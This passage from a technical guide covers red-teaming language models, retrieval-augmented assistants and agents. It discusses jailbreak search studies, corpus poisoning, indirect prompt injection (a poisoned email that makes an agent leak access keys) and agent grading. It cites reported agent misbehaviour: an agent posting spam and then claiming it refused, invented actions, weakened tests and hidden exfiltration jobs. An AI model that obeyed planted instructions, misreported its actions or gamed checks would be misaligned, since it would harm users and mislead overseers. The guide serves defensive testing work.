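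A tester can imitate some of the missing parts by pasting a document with planted instructions into the prompt. This shows whether the model tends to follow such instructions. It doesn't show whether the finished assistant would ever retrieve the document or what it could do next, because those depend on components that the test leaves out.

### Promptfoo's preset for foundation models

Promptfoo has a preset called `foundation`, a collection of plugins for testing models without an application. It saves the tester from choosing among the full catalogue of plugins, which number 157 according to Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*. Sauter's *OWASP Red Teaming* gives a sample configuration that runs the preset against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini with five delivery strategies, including one that applies well-known jailbreak templates and another that combines several jailbreak techniques in a single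 probe. The results show each prompt and response with the reason for the verdict, so the tester can check the grading.

The preset is mainly useful for choosing a model. The company would send the same probes to each candidate, once with no system prompt and once with the instructions it plans to give the assistant. It should then compare the models by probe family, because a total score can hide important differences. For an assistant that answers questions about employment law, a model that often invents rules is a worse choice than one that can be prompted to write a rude poem.

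In the sample configuration, GPT-5 mini comes directly from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1 comes through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other hosts. The comparison therefore applies to the models as those hosts run them, and another host's copy of DeepSeek-R1 could score differently.

The preset can also check a fine-tuned model, one that a company has trained further on its own examples. A new test is necessary even when those examples are harmless. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 samples of computer code. After a single pass through the data, a statistical test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. The experiment did not measure refusals, but if training on code alters prose about unrelated subjects, a company that trains a model on leave policies can't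 assume that the model's refusals are unaffected. Running the preset on the original and the fine-tuned model, with identical settings, shows whether they have changed.

Sauter warns that successful attacks on a model do not necessarily mean its deployment is insecure, because the application around it may stop them. A good score for the model does not guarantee that the deployment is secure either.

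### A study of 36 models

Bare models are easy to connect to, so a study can cover many of them. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested 36 models from 11 families. For each forbidden request, its attack program starts by sending 24 candidate prompts to the target, and a judge model, Qwen3-8B, checks whether any reply complies. If none does, a small language model rewrites and combines the most promising prompts for another round. The search ends when the judge finds a reply that complies or the program runs out of rounds.

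The evaluation tested all 36 models on 50 requests from the AdvBench collection. It also tested four of them on JailbreakBench and 11 on HarmBench, two other collections. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for every model on every collection it was tested on.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each model only in the provider's default deployment, which they define as an empty system prompt. They had proposed two more environments, a minimal instruction to be a helpful assistant and a strict safety guideline, but left both for later work. Their own formulas show what this omits. With σ(t, e) equal to 1 if the attack succeeds on request t in environment e, and 0 otherwise, they define two rates:

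`ASR = average over t of [ max over e of σ(t, e) ]`

`Transfer rate = average over t and e of σ(t, e)`

Suppose attacks on 50 requests succeed 50 times with the empty prompt, 30 times with the minimal instruction and 10 times with the strict guideline. The ASR is 100%, because every request succeeds in at least one environment, but the transfer rate is 60% (90/150). With a single environment the two rates are always equal, so the study can't show how much a system prompt would help. A company would most like to know this, because it writes the system prompt itself.

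The design does support the claim that successful attacks exist. For each model and each request, the search found at least one prompt that drew a reply the judge counted as harmful. If the judge was right, default safety training did not make any of these models safe against a persistent attacker. The newest targets date from 2025, so the result does not establish whether the same is true of later models.

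The evidence on the judge is fairly reassuring. Alotaibi and Ahmed regraded 365 of the replies with GPT-4 and another model. GPT-4's grades differed from Qwen3-8B's on 60 replies, and GPT-4 was more lenient on 54 of those. However, the replies came from only five of the 36 targets. Using a judge inside the search loop is also risky, because the program stops and records a success at the first reply the judge wrongly accepts.

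The study cannot rank the models because they all have the same score. The number of attempts each one withstood would be more informative, but attempt budgets have their own problems, and Alotaibi and Ahmed kept query logs for only five targets. The runs were also not independent. The program saved successful prompts and reused them, so models tested later faced an attacker with more saved prompts. In a separate experiment without saved prompts and with a limit of 100 rounds, the attack on Llama-3.3-70B failed on one request out of 50.

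The study also cannot show whether hosted models are safer than local ones. The local models ran with weights rounded to 4 bits and without a provider's filters, while the hosted models ran behind whatever defences their providers had in place. Any difference could have come from the model, the rounding or the filters.

### Which model is behind the endpoint

Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the hosted models as running at full precision, but users of hosted models cannot see which model the provider deploys or how it runs (*IMMACULATE*, 2026). Alotaibi and Ahmed also caution that providers may update the weights without changing the endpoint's name.

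Gao and colleagues turned this into a statistical question: do the endpoint's replies come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy? The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each, and measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same character or token (a word or part of a word). The test then estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

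`MMD = similarity within the trusted sample + similarity within the endpoint's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples`

Each term is an average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. Suppose two replies from the same source agree in 12 positions on average. Ignoring a scaling factor, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0 if replies from different sources also agree in 12, and 12 + 12 − 18 = 6 if they agree in only 9. To test whether 6 is too large to be due to chance, the tester repeatedly draws two samples from the trusted copy and calculates the distance between them.

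In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration to a model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included rounded weights and watermarks, which are statistical marks that providers add to text so they can recognise it later. The test was much less likely to detect weights rounded only to 16 bits.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven deviated from Meta's published weights, even though the audit accepted either full or 16-bit precision. Only two companies disclosed optimisations that could alter the output. One endpoint differed from its Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

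A deviation does not prove that a provider swapped the model, because heavier rounding or a wrongly implemented sampling setting could also cause it. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection, and others can check the result using the published code and data.

#### Audits since 2024

Later work has focused on substitutions that are harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another statistical test and notes that a provider can evade audits by substituting the model at random or by recognising benchmark questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines gateways that send only part of their traffic to another model, which a short check can easily miss.

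Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial resellers that offer well-known models without regional restrictions. They found 17 of these services used across 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three services. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, a fingerprinting tool matched the replies to a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5, for example, most resembled a small open model called GLM-4-9B.

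In a controlled check with known models, the tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, so error is unlikely to explain all 11 flags. The result covers three unofficial resellers and does not show that official providers do the same.

In their jailbreak tests, Zhang and colleagues used a judge to score each reply for harmfulness. With an attack that reverses the characters of a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.90 on Google's official endpoint and about 0.67 through the resellers. With an encoding attack on GPT-5 mini, one reseller's endpoint scored 0.04 and the official one 0.02. A red team using a reseller could therefore have understated or overstated the risk.

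Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most instructive example of why a correct model name is not enough to define a red team's target. The fingerprinting tool identified it correctly on all three services, but the equality test from Gao and colleagues found that its replies to both sets of harmful requests differed from the official ones. Its accuracy on medical exam questions also fell from about 84% to 37%. The endpoints may well have run the right model with different settings, filters or instructions.

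*CertClaim* (2026) objects that equality tests compare an endpoint with a single reference configuration, so an honest provider's change of settings looks like a substitution. This is a serious fault in a test meant to expose fraud, but it matters less to a red team, because changing the system prompt or sampling settings can alter the attack success rate as much as changing the weights.

When a model's identity is in dispute, *KBF* (2026) reports better results from asking questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, where each model tends to repeat its own wrong answers. Across 16 endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. The tester needs access to the official endpoint for comparison, so the method cannot check the official provider.

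The company with the staff assistant can protect its measurements more simply. Before each red-team run, it can send the endpoint a fixed set of harmless prompts, ten times each, and compare the replies with those from the previous run. The expense is negligible, since each audit by Gao and colleagues cost less than a dollar. If the replies have shifted, the company should repeat its baseline before attributing a lower ASR to its own fixes. Finding no shift is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, because the equality test missed about 19% of substitutions in the controlled check by Zhang and colleagues.

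### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also separates a model from the system around it, and the duty to carry out adversarial testing depends on this distinction. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many downstream systems. Under Recital 97, a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface. In these terms, the rented model is a general-purpose AI model, and the staff assistant is an AI system.

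Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The model's provider must evaluate the model, conduct and document adversarial testing, and use the results to identify and reduce systemic risks.

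The text adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2025 and allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A company that only rents such a model has no duty under Article 55, although other parts of the Act may cover its assistant as an AI system. It also can't rely on the provider's tests for its own purposes, because they cover large-scale harms from the model and not smaller ones such as a leaked salary.

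## Retrieval-augmented systems as targets

The second version of the staff assistant searches the company's handbook, leave rules and personnel files before the model answers a question. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write this process as a formula:

`r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)`

The query, q, is the employee's question. D_k is the set of k documents that the search ranks highest for q, and i is an instruction, such as to answer only from those documents. The template, ⊕, joins all three into one input, from which the model, G, produces the response, r. For a bare model, the formula becomes `r = G(i′ ⊕ q)`, where i′ is an instruction that doesn't mention documents.

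The query both determines which documents the search selects and becomes part of the model's input, so a tester who rewords a probe may also change D_k.

### How documents reach the model

During ingestion, software extracts the text from the company's files and stores it in a searchable collection called the corpus. The software can pick up text that human readers would miss, such as a comment or white lettering on a white page. It then cuts long files into chunks, which are the "documents" in the formula. An and colleagues, for example, split Wikipedia at paragraph breaks and joined short paragraphs until each chunk had at least 1,000 characters.

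Chunking can cause errors without any attacker. A policy might grant ten days of carer's leave in one chunk and limit it to permanent staff in the next. If the system retrieves only the first chunk, the assistant may tell a temporary worker that they qualify.

The retriever scores the chunks against the query and passes the k highest-scoring ones to the model. A keyword method such as BM25 favours chunks that share words with the query, especially rare words. Other retrievers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

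A permission filter should restrict the search to chunks that the user may read. Some systems instead search everything and rely on the instruction i to stop the model from revealing private material. In such a system, a question about Maria's pay can put her salary into the model's input, and it stays out of the reply only if the model follows the instruction. Filtering before the search is safer, provided that ingestion copied each file's permissions correctly.

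### Entry points and assets

An attacker can reach the model through the query or through the corpus. Anyone with an account can write a query, and writing to the corpus is sometimes just as easy. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives three examples: an indexed web page, a product review and a support ticket. For the staff assistant, the obvious route is the planted CV. A planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter that checks only users' messages can't catch it.

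Attacks on a retrieval-augmented system can threaten its private documents and the accuracy of its answers. The main types of probe differ in which of these they threaten and in the access a tester needs.

| Probe family | Entry point | Asset at risk | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document extraction | Query | Private documents | A user account and a list of what it may read |
| Access across roles | Query | Private documents | Accounts with at least two different roles |
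| Corpus poisoning | Corpus | Truth of the answer | A corpus that the tester may write to |
| Indirect injection | Corpus | Either | A writable corpus, or control of the text placed in the model's input |
| Invented sources | Query | Truth of the answer | A user account, and the real documents for checking |

### Document extraction and access across roles

According to Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, an extraction query succeeds only if it brings private material into D_k and then gets the model to reproduce it. An attacker can send many queries on different topics and collect a little from each reply. Qi and colleagues therefore define the attacker's aim in terms of coverage, the amount of the targeted material that appears across all the replies combined.

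Coverage can differ greatly from the ASR. Suppose 20 of 50 probes each extract a personnel file from a corpus of 600 files, for an ASR of 40%. The attacker has obtained 1 of the 600 files if all 20 replies expose the same one, but 20 if each reply exposes a different one.

The benchmark includes defences at several points in the pipeline. One uses a classifier to reject suspicious queries before the search. Another sets a minimum similarity score, so the retriever drops weak matches even when they rank among the best k. However, a strict minimum also removes useful documents. After retrieval, the system can instruct the model to withhold private text or to summarise instead of quoting. Summarising offers limited protection, since even a one-line summary of Maria's file can contain her salary.

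Promptfoo's *RAG Document Exfiltration Plugin* generates probes of this kind and checks for verbatim or summarised disclosure. One of its sample probes is a request for the full text of a company's dress code. The staff assistant would be correct to answer a similar request in full, because its target definition lists the handbook among the documents the user may see.

A tester can make grading easier by adding a fictitious employee with an unusual salary to a test copy of the corpus. If that exact figure appears in a reply to someone without permission to see it, the system has leaked the salary rather than invented one.

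Testers check access across roles by sending the same query from accounts with different permissions. According to Promptfoo, access-control tests don't apply to a system with only one user role. A sample Promptfoo configuration copied on DagsHub sends the role "engineering" with every message to a company's internal document assistant. Running the same probes with other roles would show whether the answers change as they should.

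A tester who sees only the reply may miss a failure. If the fictitious employee's file is in D_k when an ordinary colleague asks about it, the permission filter has failed, even if the model refuses to quote the file. Promptfoo's *How to red team RAG applications* includes a sample script that returns the retrieved documents along with the reply, so a tester can check whether the file was retrieved. Authorisation flaws in the surrounding software can expose the same files without involving the model.

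### Corpus poisoning and indirect injection

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds or changes a document so that the system gives a false answer. *CleanBase* (2026) describes an attack called PoisonedRAG, which splits the malicious document into two parts. One part makes the retriever select the document for a particular question, and the other makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Such a document could give the staff assistant a false deadline for claiming leave.

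Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning* describes a test in which the tester generates poisoned versions of some documents, adds them to the knowledge base and runs a scan for the intended false result, such as a wrong address for customer support. The company should use a separate copy of the corpus, because a false leave rule in the live one would mislead real employees. It should also not poison copies of real personnel files, because Promptfoo's command sends the complete contents of the original documents to a remote service and has no local alternative.

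Indirect injection also uses the corpus, but the planted text contains instructions for the model instead of false facts. Promptfoo's poisoning tool generates both kinds of document, so a tester should separate the results for each kind before deciding what to fix.

A shorter method leaves out the corpus altogether. With Promptfoo's *Indirect Prompt Injection Plugin*, the tester names the part of the prompt template that holds untrusted text, such as the retrieved chunks, and Promptfoo inserts the attack there. The test fails if the model follows the inserted instruction. This measures only the second factor in the following product:

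`P(attack succeeds) = P(document retrieved) × P(model obeys, given that the document is retrieved)`

Malicious text planted in a document collection may never reach the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that most evaluations assume the malicious text is already in the model's input. They planted ordinary malicious text in 11 standard search collections and ran natural queries. The search never retrieved it, because legitimate documents matched the queries better.

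Optimising the planted text for a chosen query then raised retrieval to nearly 100% across eight embedding models. The attacker in this experiment could plant only one document and had no access to the rest of the corpus, but could send text to the embedding model and knew which query to aim for. In one demonstration, GPT-4o worked in a system of several agents that used retrieval as a tool. A single poisoned email caused it to send out private access keys in over 80% of trials, although the user had only asked for a summary of emails on a common topic.

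Suppose the model in the staff assistant follows 40% of the planted instructions that reach it. A test of the whole system would give an ASR of 0% if the retriever never selects the planted documents and 40% if it always does. A score of zero therefore means little unless the tester has checked whether the documents reached the model. The planted CV needs less optimisation than most attacks, because a manager who asks about the applicant by name is already looking for that document.

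Some tools do not make this check. Raginject does, by planting attack documents in a real store and scoring whether the retriever returns them. Its developer says that, among older tools, garak sends its planted text inside a single prompt, while Promptfoo generates poisoned documents but leaves the tester to load them and has no built-in score for retrieval. The developer has an interest in the comparison, but the description of Promptfoo matches Promptfoo's own instructions.

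### Invented sources

Employees are more likely to trust an answer that cites a section of the handbook, so a false citation can do more damage than a vague answer. Promptfoo's *RAG Source Attribution Plugin* asks for policy numbers, section references and exact quotations to test whether the system makes them up. Under its published criteria, any response that confidently cites a specific document fails, and one that hedges or recommends checking the official source passes.

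These criteria don't include a comparison with the real corpus, so the grader could count a citation as invented even if the staff assistant correctly cites section 4.2 of the handbook. If an assistant is supposed to cite its sources, the company should check every failure against the documents before reporting an ASR. LatticeFlow, a vendor of AI evaluations, instead uses test questions with known evidence passages and expected source documents. This takes more preparation but can distinguish real citations from invented ones.

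A citation can also be real but misleading. Wallat, de Rijke and Anand (2025) distinguish citation correctness (the cited document supports the statement) from citation faithfulness (the model relied on the document). A model may produce an answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to agree. A tester who can edit the corpus can check for this by changing the annual leave in the handbook from 25 to 27 days. If the assistant still answers 25 and cites the handbook, it is not relying on the text it cites.

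### Harmful answers with and without retrieval

All of these probes test for failures that involve the company's documents. Retrieval can also affect how a model responds to harmful requests unrelated to the company, even when nobody has tampered with the corpus.

An and colleagues tested this with 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions from nine datasets, covering 16 risk categories. Each model answered every question first without documents and then with five chunks that BM25 retrieved from about 20 million chunks of English Wikipedia. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged whether each answer was unsafe, and it agreed with another judge 85% of the time.

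Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

An and colleagues checked whether Wikipedia contained the harmful answers. They labelled each question's set of five chunks as unsafe if at least one chunk contained a harmful answer, and only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The next table gives the share of unsafe answers in each situation.

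| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
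| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |

Unsafe documents had the larger effect on any single answer, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, safe documents contributed about 7.5 percentage points (94.7% × 7.9%) of the 9.2% total, and unsafe documents contributed about 1.7 points.

Gemma-7B appears to be an exception, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. An and colleagues conclude that it was bad at using documents rather than safe. Zephyr-Beta was already so unsafe that retrieval changed little, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet stayed close to its original score.

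An and colleagues read some of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model turned harmless information to a harmful use, and sometimes it added harmful information from its training despite the instruction to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training, which mostly consists of questions without documents, does not carry over well to summarising sources, but the study doesn't test that explanation directly.

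Their method of labelling documents also has a weakness. They counted a document as unsafe only if two models agreed that it was, then manually removed false alarms. This makes the unsafe label reliable, but a harmful document that either model missed would count as safe. Some of the 7.9% could therefore have come from documents that did contain the answer.

### Jailbreaks built for a bare model

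Retrieval made direct harmful requests more successful but optimised jailbreaks less successful. An and colleagues tested two gradient-based attack programs, GCG and AutoDAN, which optimise text added to a harmful question. They attacked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-V0.3, each with 50 questions that the model had refused both with and without retrieved documents, and ran each program five times per question.

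The programs first optimised the added text, s, against the bare model. The resulting prompts worked well on bare Llama-3-8B, but most failed once the system added documents, regardless of how many. The gap was smaller for Mistral-V0.3. An and colleagues do not establish why these prompts failed. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the programs had optimised the text for an input with a different instruction and no documents.

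They then optimised the text with documents present. The program retrieved five documents for the original question and kept them fixed while it searched for s. The new prompts succeeded often against those documents and less often in the full test. Here the cause is clearer, because the added text changed the query and therefore the search results:

`Optimised on: G(i ⊕ R(q) ⊕ (q + s))`

`Tested on: G(i ⊕ R(q + s) ⊕ (q + s))`

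R(q) stands for the documents that the retriever selects for q. The prompts optimised with documents included worked better than those built for the model alone, and they worked best when the test used the same number of documents as the optimisation.

A company that reuses jailbreaks from tests of the bare model could therefore get a reassuringly low attack success rate (ASR) even if its assistant answers more harmful questions than the model did alone. Its tests should also include plain harmful requests and let the attacking program revise its probes against the assistant. The experiment covers only two models and two attacks that require access to the model's weights, so it can't show how well jailbreaks written by people carry over from the bare model to the assistant.

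All 11 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be used to estimate the safety of a current model. The study also did not include models trained specifically for retrieval.

### RAG-Safety-Bench

A newer benchmark separates the possible causes more carefully. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five open models the same 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

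- no documents;
- a Wikipedia article containing at least part of the harmful answer;
- articles on the same subject without the answer;
- random articles on harmless subjects.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied the articles directly instead of using a retriever, so a poor search could not make a model look safe. A separate model checked that the articles on the same subject did not contain the answer, which addresses the labelling problem in the earlier study. Three safety judges graded each response, which counted as harmful if at least two flagged it.

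All five models gave harmful responses most often when an article contained the answer. The effect of merely related articles depended on the model. With these articles, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B gave harmful responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4-14B's rate was very low but still slightly higher than without documents, while Qwen-2.5-7B's was noticeably higher. In one case, Qwen-2.5-7B acknowledged that the articles lacked the requested information but still gave harmful instructions.

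Every model behaved most safely when given random articles. This counts against the idea that a longer input alone weakens a model's safeguards. The instruction to answer from documents is also unlikely to weaken them on its own, because the models received it with the random articles too.

However, many of the refusals in the random condition had little to do with safety. The models declined because the articles did not contain the answer, and they might have complied if the search had found it. A grader that records every refusal as a success for the defence would therefore overstate the system's safety. For the staff assistant, the grader should record "I can't find that in the documents" and "I can't share a colleague's salary" as different results.

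#### Accuracy is a separate measure

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured accuracy, the share of responses that conveyed the specific information in a reference answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the harmful questions was 6.4% without documents, 41.3% with an article containing the answer, 4.3% with related articles and 0.3% with random ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 15.9%, 82.9%, 17.3% and 2.3%.

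Harmfulness rates were lower than these accuracy rates. The judges passed some accurate responses that described historical events or nonviolent crimes, though they probably should have flagged them. In other accurate responses, the model added a note that the information was for educational purposes. With Qwen-2.5-7B, related articles barely changed accuracy but made responses more harmful, so the model was presumably giving harmful information other than the reference answer.

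The judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.66 for one pair and below 0.5 for the other two. On questions about fraud and scams, one judge flagged 0.2% of responses, while the others flagged about 15% and 16%. All three showed similar overall trends, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single rate.

#### What survives of the 2025 claim

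Both studies support the claim that a safety score for a bare model does not carry over to a RAG system. The more surprising claim, that safe documents can make a model less safe, holds only for some models. In the newer study, the effect was clear for Qwen-2.5-7B and slight for Phi-4-14B. The two studies had no models in common and used different documents and judges, so comparing them can't explain why the effect was so much more widespread in the 2025 study.

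An and colleagues also concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. Phi-4-14B and Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern, but Qwen-2.5-7B went from third safest without documents to least safe with relevant ones. A company choosing a model for the staff assistant should therefore compare the candidates when they are given documents.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because the questions would have breached the providers' terms of service. The largest model they tested has 14 billion parameters, and they ran the benchmark only once. The earlier study included two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, but neither is current. The evidence is therefore weakest for current commercial models, the kind most companies would rent.

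### Fixed documents or the whole pipeline

A tester can supply fixed documents to the generator, as in RAG-Safety-Bench, or send probes through the whole pipeline. A company that runs a RAG system should do both, because the first method tests only the generator, while the second also tests retrieval.

Fixed documents are better for comparing models or instructions because every candidate receives the same D_k, the test is easy to repeat, and a failure must come from the generator or its instructions. But this method assumes that ingestion, ranking and permission filtering work. It can't show whether an ordinary employee's question would retrieve Maria's file, so tests of extraction and access across roles need to run the whole pipeline.

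*MIRROR* (2026) proposes an automated attacker for RAG systems that use tools. It warns that attack success measured only in a simulator can overstate the real risk, while complete tests are resource-intensive. It therefore searches for attacks under a fixed budget, then verifies them on the real target. The company can do something similar with indirect injection. It would try many planted instructions with fixed documents, then add the successful ones to a copy of the corpus and ask the questions that employees normally ask. It should write some of the planted documents to rank highly, as a serious attacker would.

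The whole-pipeline test should record the retrieved chunks for every probe. Suppose the company plants 20 documents, the retriever selects 5 of them, and the model follows the instructions in 3. The attack success rate (ASR) is 15% (3/20), but the model followed 60% of the instructions that reached it (3/5). If a new ranking method selects only 1 of the documents and the model doesn't follow its instructions, the ASR falls to 0%. The model may still be as easy to manipulate as before, and rerunning all 20 documents as fixed input would test this.

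## Agents as targets

The third version of the staff assistant can look up leave balances and book leave as well as search the company's documents. A successful attack can change a record in the booking system, and the employee may see no sign of the change in the assistant's reply. Testers therefore need more evidence than they would for a chatbot and must control what the agent can access.

### The agent loop

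An agent works in a loop. Suppose Priya, an employee, asks the assistant to book next Friday off if she has enough leave.

1. The software assembles the model's input from the company's instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and Priya's request.
2. The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments for it, in this case the leave-balance tool and Priya's staff number.
3. Ordinary code runs the tool and adds the result, four days, to the model's input.
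4. The model reads the longer input and chooses again. It calls the booking tool, and the code adds the confirmation.
5. The model writes a reply to Priya, which ends the loop.

The model only produces text. The code around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions and can refuse to carry out others.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, write a run as a trajectory:

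`τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T)`

Here o_t is what the agent observes at step t, and a_t is the action it takes, including the arguments of any tool call. Each observation usually stays in the model's input, so text an attacker placed in the first tool result can influence every later choice. The model may also choose different tools on different runs, so repeated attempts matter even more than with a chatbot.

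### Entry points

The bare model's only entry point was the user's message. The agent has at least five.

| Entry point | Example in the staff assistant | Who could write the text |
|---|---|---|
| User message | An employee types a request | Anyone with an account |
| Tool output | A search returns a CV, or a leave record contains a comment | Anyone who can add to those records |
| Tool description | The supplier of the booking system changes the text that explains its tool | The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems |
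| Memory | The assistant saves a note in one conversation and reads it in a later one | Anyone who can get the assistant to save a note |
| Other agents | A separate agent that screens CVs passes on a summary | Anyone who can influence that agent |

Tool output often exposes an agent to more people than any other input does, because many of those who write the material have no account on the system. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, includes an attacker who buys advertising space on a website and hides an instruction in the banner's description for screen readers. Human visitors don't see the instruction, but a web agent that uses the page's accessibility data reads it. Document search is one of the staff assistant's tools, so a poisoned document also reaches the assistant as tool output.

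A malicious tool description can influence a model even if the model never calls that tool, because the model reads all the tool descriptions at the start of a run. The risk is greater when tools come from outside suppliers, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Promptfoo has a probe family for MCP attacks and another that checks whether a system reveals its list of tools.

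When an agent has memory, an attack in one conversation can cause harm in a later one. An attacker might get the agent to save a false note that misleads it in the next conversation. A tester who resets all stored data after each conversation would delete the note before it had any effect, so tests of memory have to delay the reset until after the second conversation.

Research has concentrated on what agents read. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 65.9% covered the perception layer, where information enters the agent, while 4.7% covered the action layer. Only 3.5% covered agents that execute code.

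### Evidence for the grader

An agent's grader needs the reply, the trace (the record of the agent's model calls, tool calls and their results) and the state of the environment after the run.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which presents a platform for red teaming agents, reports that an agent running GPT-5.1 opened a product page, typed spam into the review form and submitted it. In its final message, the agent then declined to help with posting spam. A grader that read only this message would have recorded a refusal.

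Testers can read the trace to see what the agent attempted and check the environment to see what changed. The next table applies this to a probe meant to get the staff assistant to book leave in a colleague's name.

| Final text | Trace | Booking database | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No booking call | Unchanged | The attack failed |
| Refusal | Booking call for the colleague | New booking | The attack succeeded, although the text suggests otherwise |
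| "All done" | No booking call | Unchanged | The model invented the booking |
| "All done" | Booking call for the colleague, rejected | Unchanged | The attack manipulated the model, but the permission check stopped the booking |

If the permission check is inside the target boundary, the rejected booking counts as a failed attack. The company should still record it separately, because only the check prevented harm.

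A list of tool calls can also be ambiguous without context. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) define the safety judge as a function J(u, s, τ) of the user's instruction, the state of the environment and the sequence of tool calls. Their example is an agent that transfers money using an outdated account number, so the harm comes from a single argument in one call. The agent calls the right tool and its reply may be polite, so a filter on its language can't catch the error.

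Asking a model whether an action is risky is a poor substitute for recording what it does. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) evaluated nine models and measured the gap between identifying a risk and acting safely. The gap was almost uncorrelated with the models' capability (−0.06). All nine models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Coding agents

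A coding agent reads a software project, runs commands and edits files. Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins* lists 13 probe families for this type of agent. Most depend on something the staff assistant lacks, such as a terminal or a set of software tests.

Several families use a canary, a unique made-up value that the tester plants and the agent should not read or repeat. Others use a hash, a short value that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does. The table describes eight of the families.

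| Probe family | Failure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repository prompt injection | The agent follows an instruction hidden in the project's files | A canary in the agent's output or a file |
| Terminal output injection | The agent treats text printed by a command as an instruction | A marker from the terminal appears in the reply |
| Secret environment read | The agent reads a credential meant only for the program that launched it | A fake credential in the trace or output |
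| Sandbox read escape | The agent reads files outside its assigned folder | A canary from outside the folder |
| Verifier sabotage | The agent weakens a test instead of fixing the code | A changed hash for the test file |
| Network egress bypass | The agent contacts an address that the rules forbid | The log of a server that the tester controls |
| Delayed CI exfiltration | The agent leaves behind an automated job that will leak data later | Changes to the project's automation files |
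| Generated vulnerability | The agent writes insecure code in response to an ordinary request | The code itself |

In delayed exfiltration, an agent leaves a file that will leak data the next time a continuous integration (CI) job runs. Developers use these automated jobs to build and test each change. No data has left the system when the agent's run ends, and the agent may describe its work as a routine improvement, so a tester has to inspect the environment after the run to find the file.

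Promptfoo's grader starts with definite evidence such as canaries and hashes. For some families it then looks for known patterns, such as code that skips a test. If these checks find nothing, a language model grades the run using written criteria and a summary of the trace.

This reliance on canaries limits the choice of delivery strategies. Promptfoo automatically excludes strategies that encode or rewrite prompts, because they garble the planted values. The sample configuration just above the warning about this exclusion includes one of the excluded strategies, `jailbreak:composite`, so a tester who copied the sample would presumably get only two of its three strategies.

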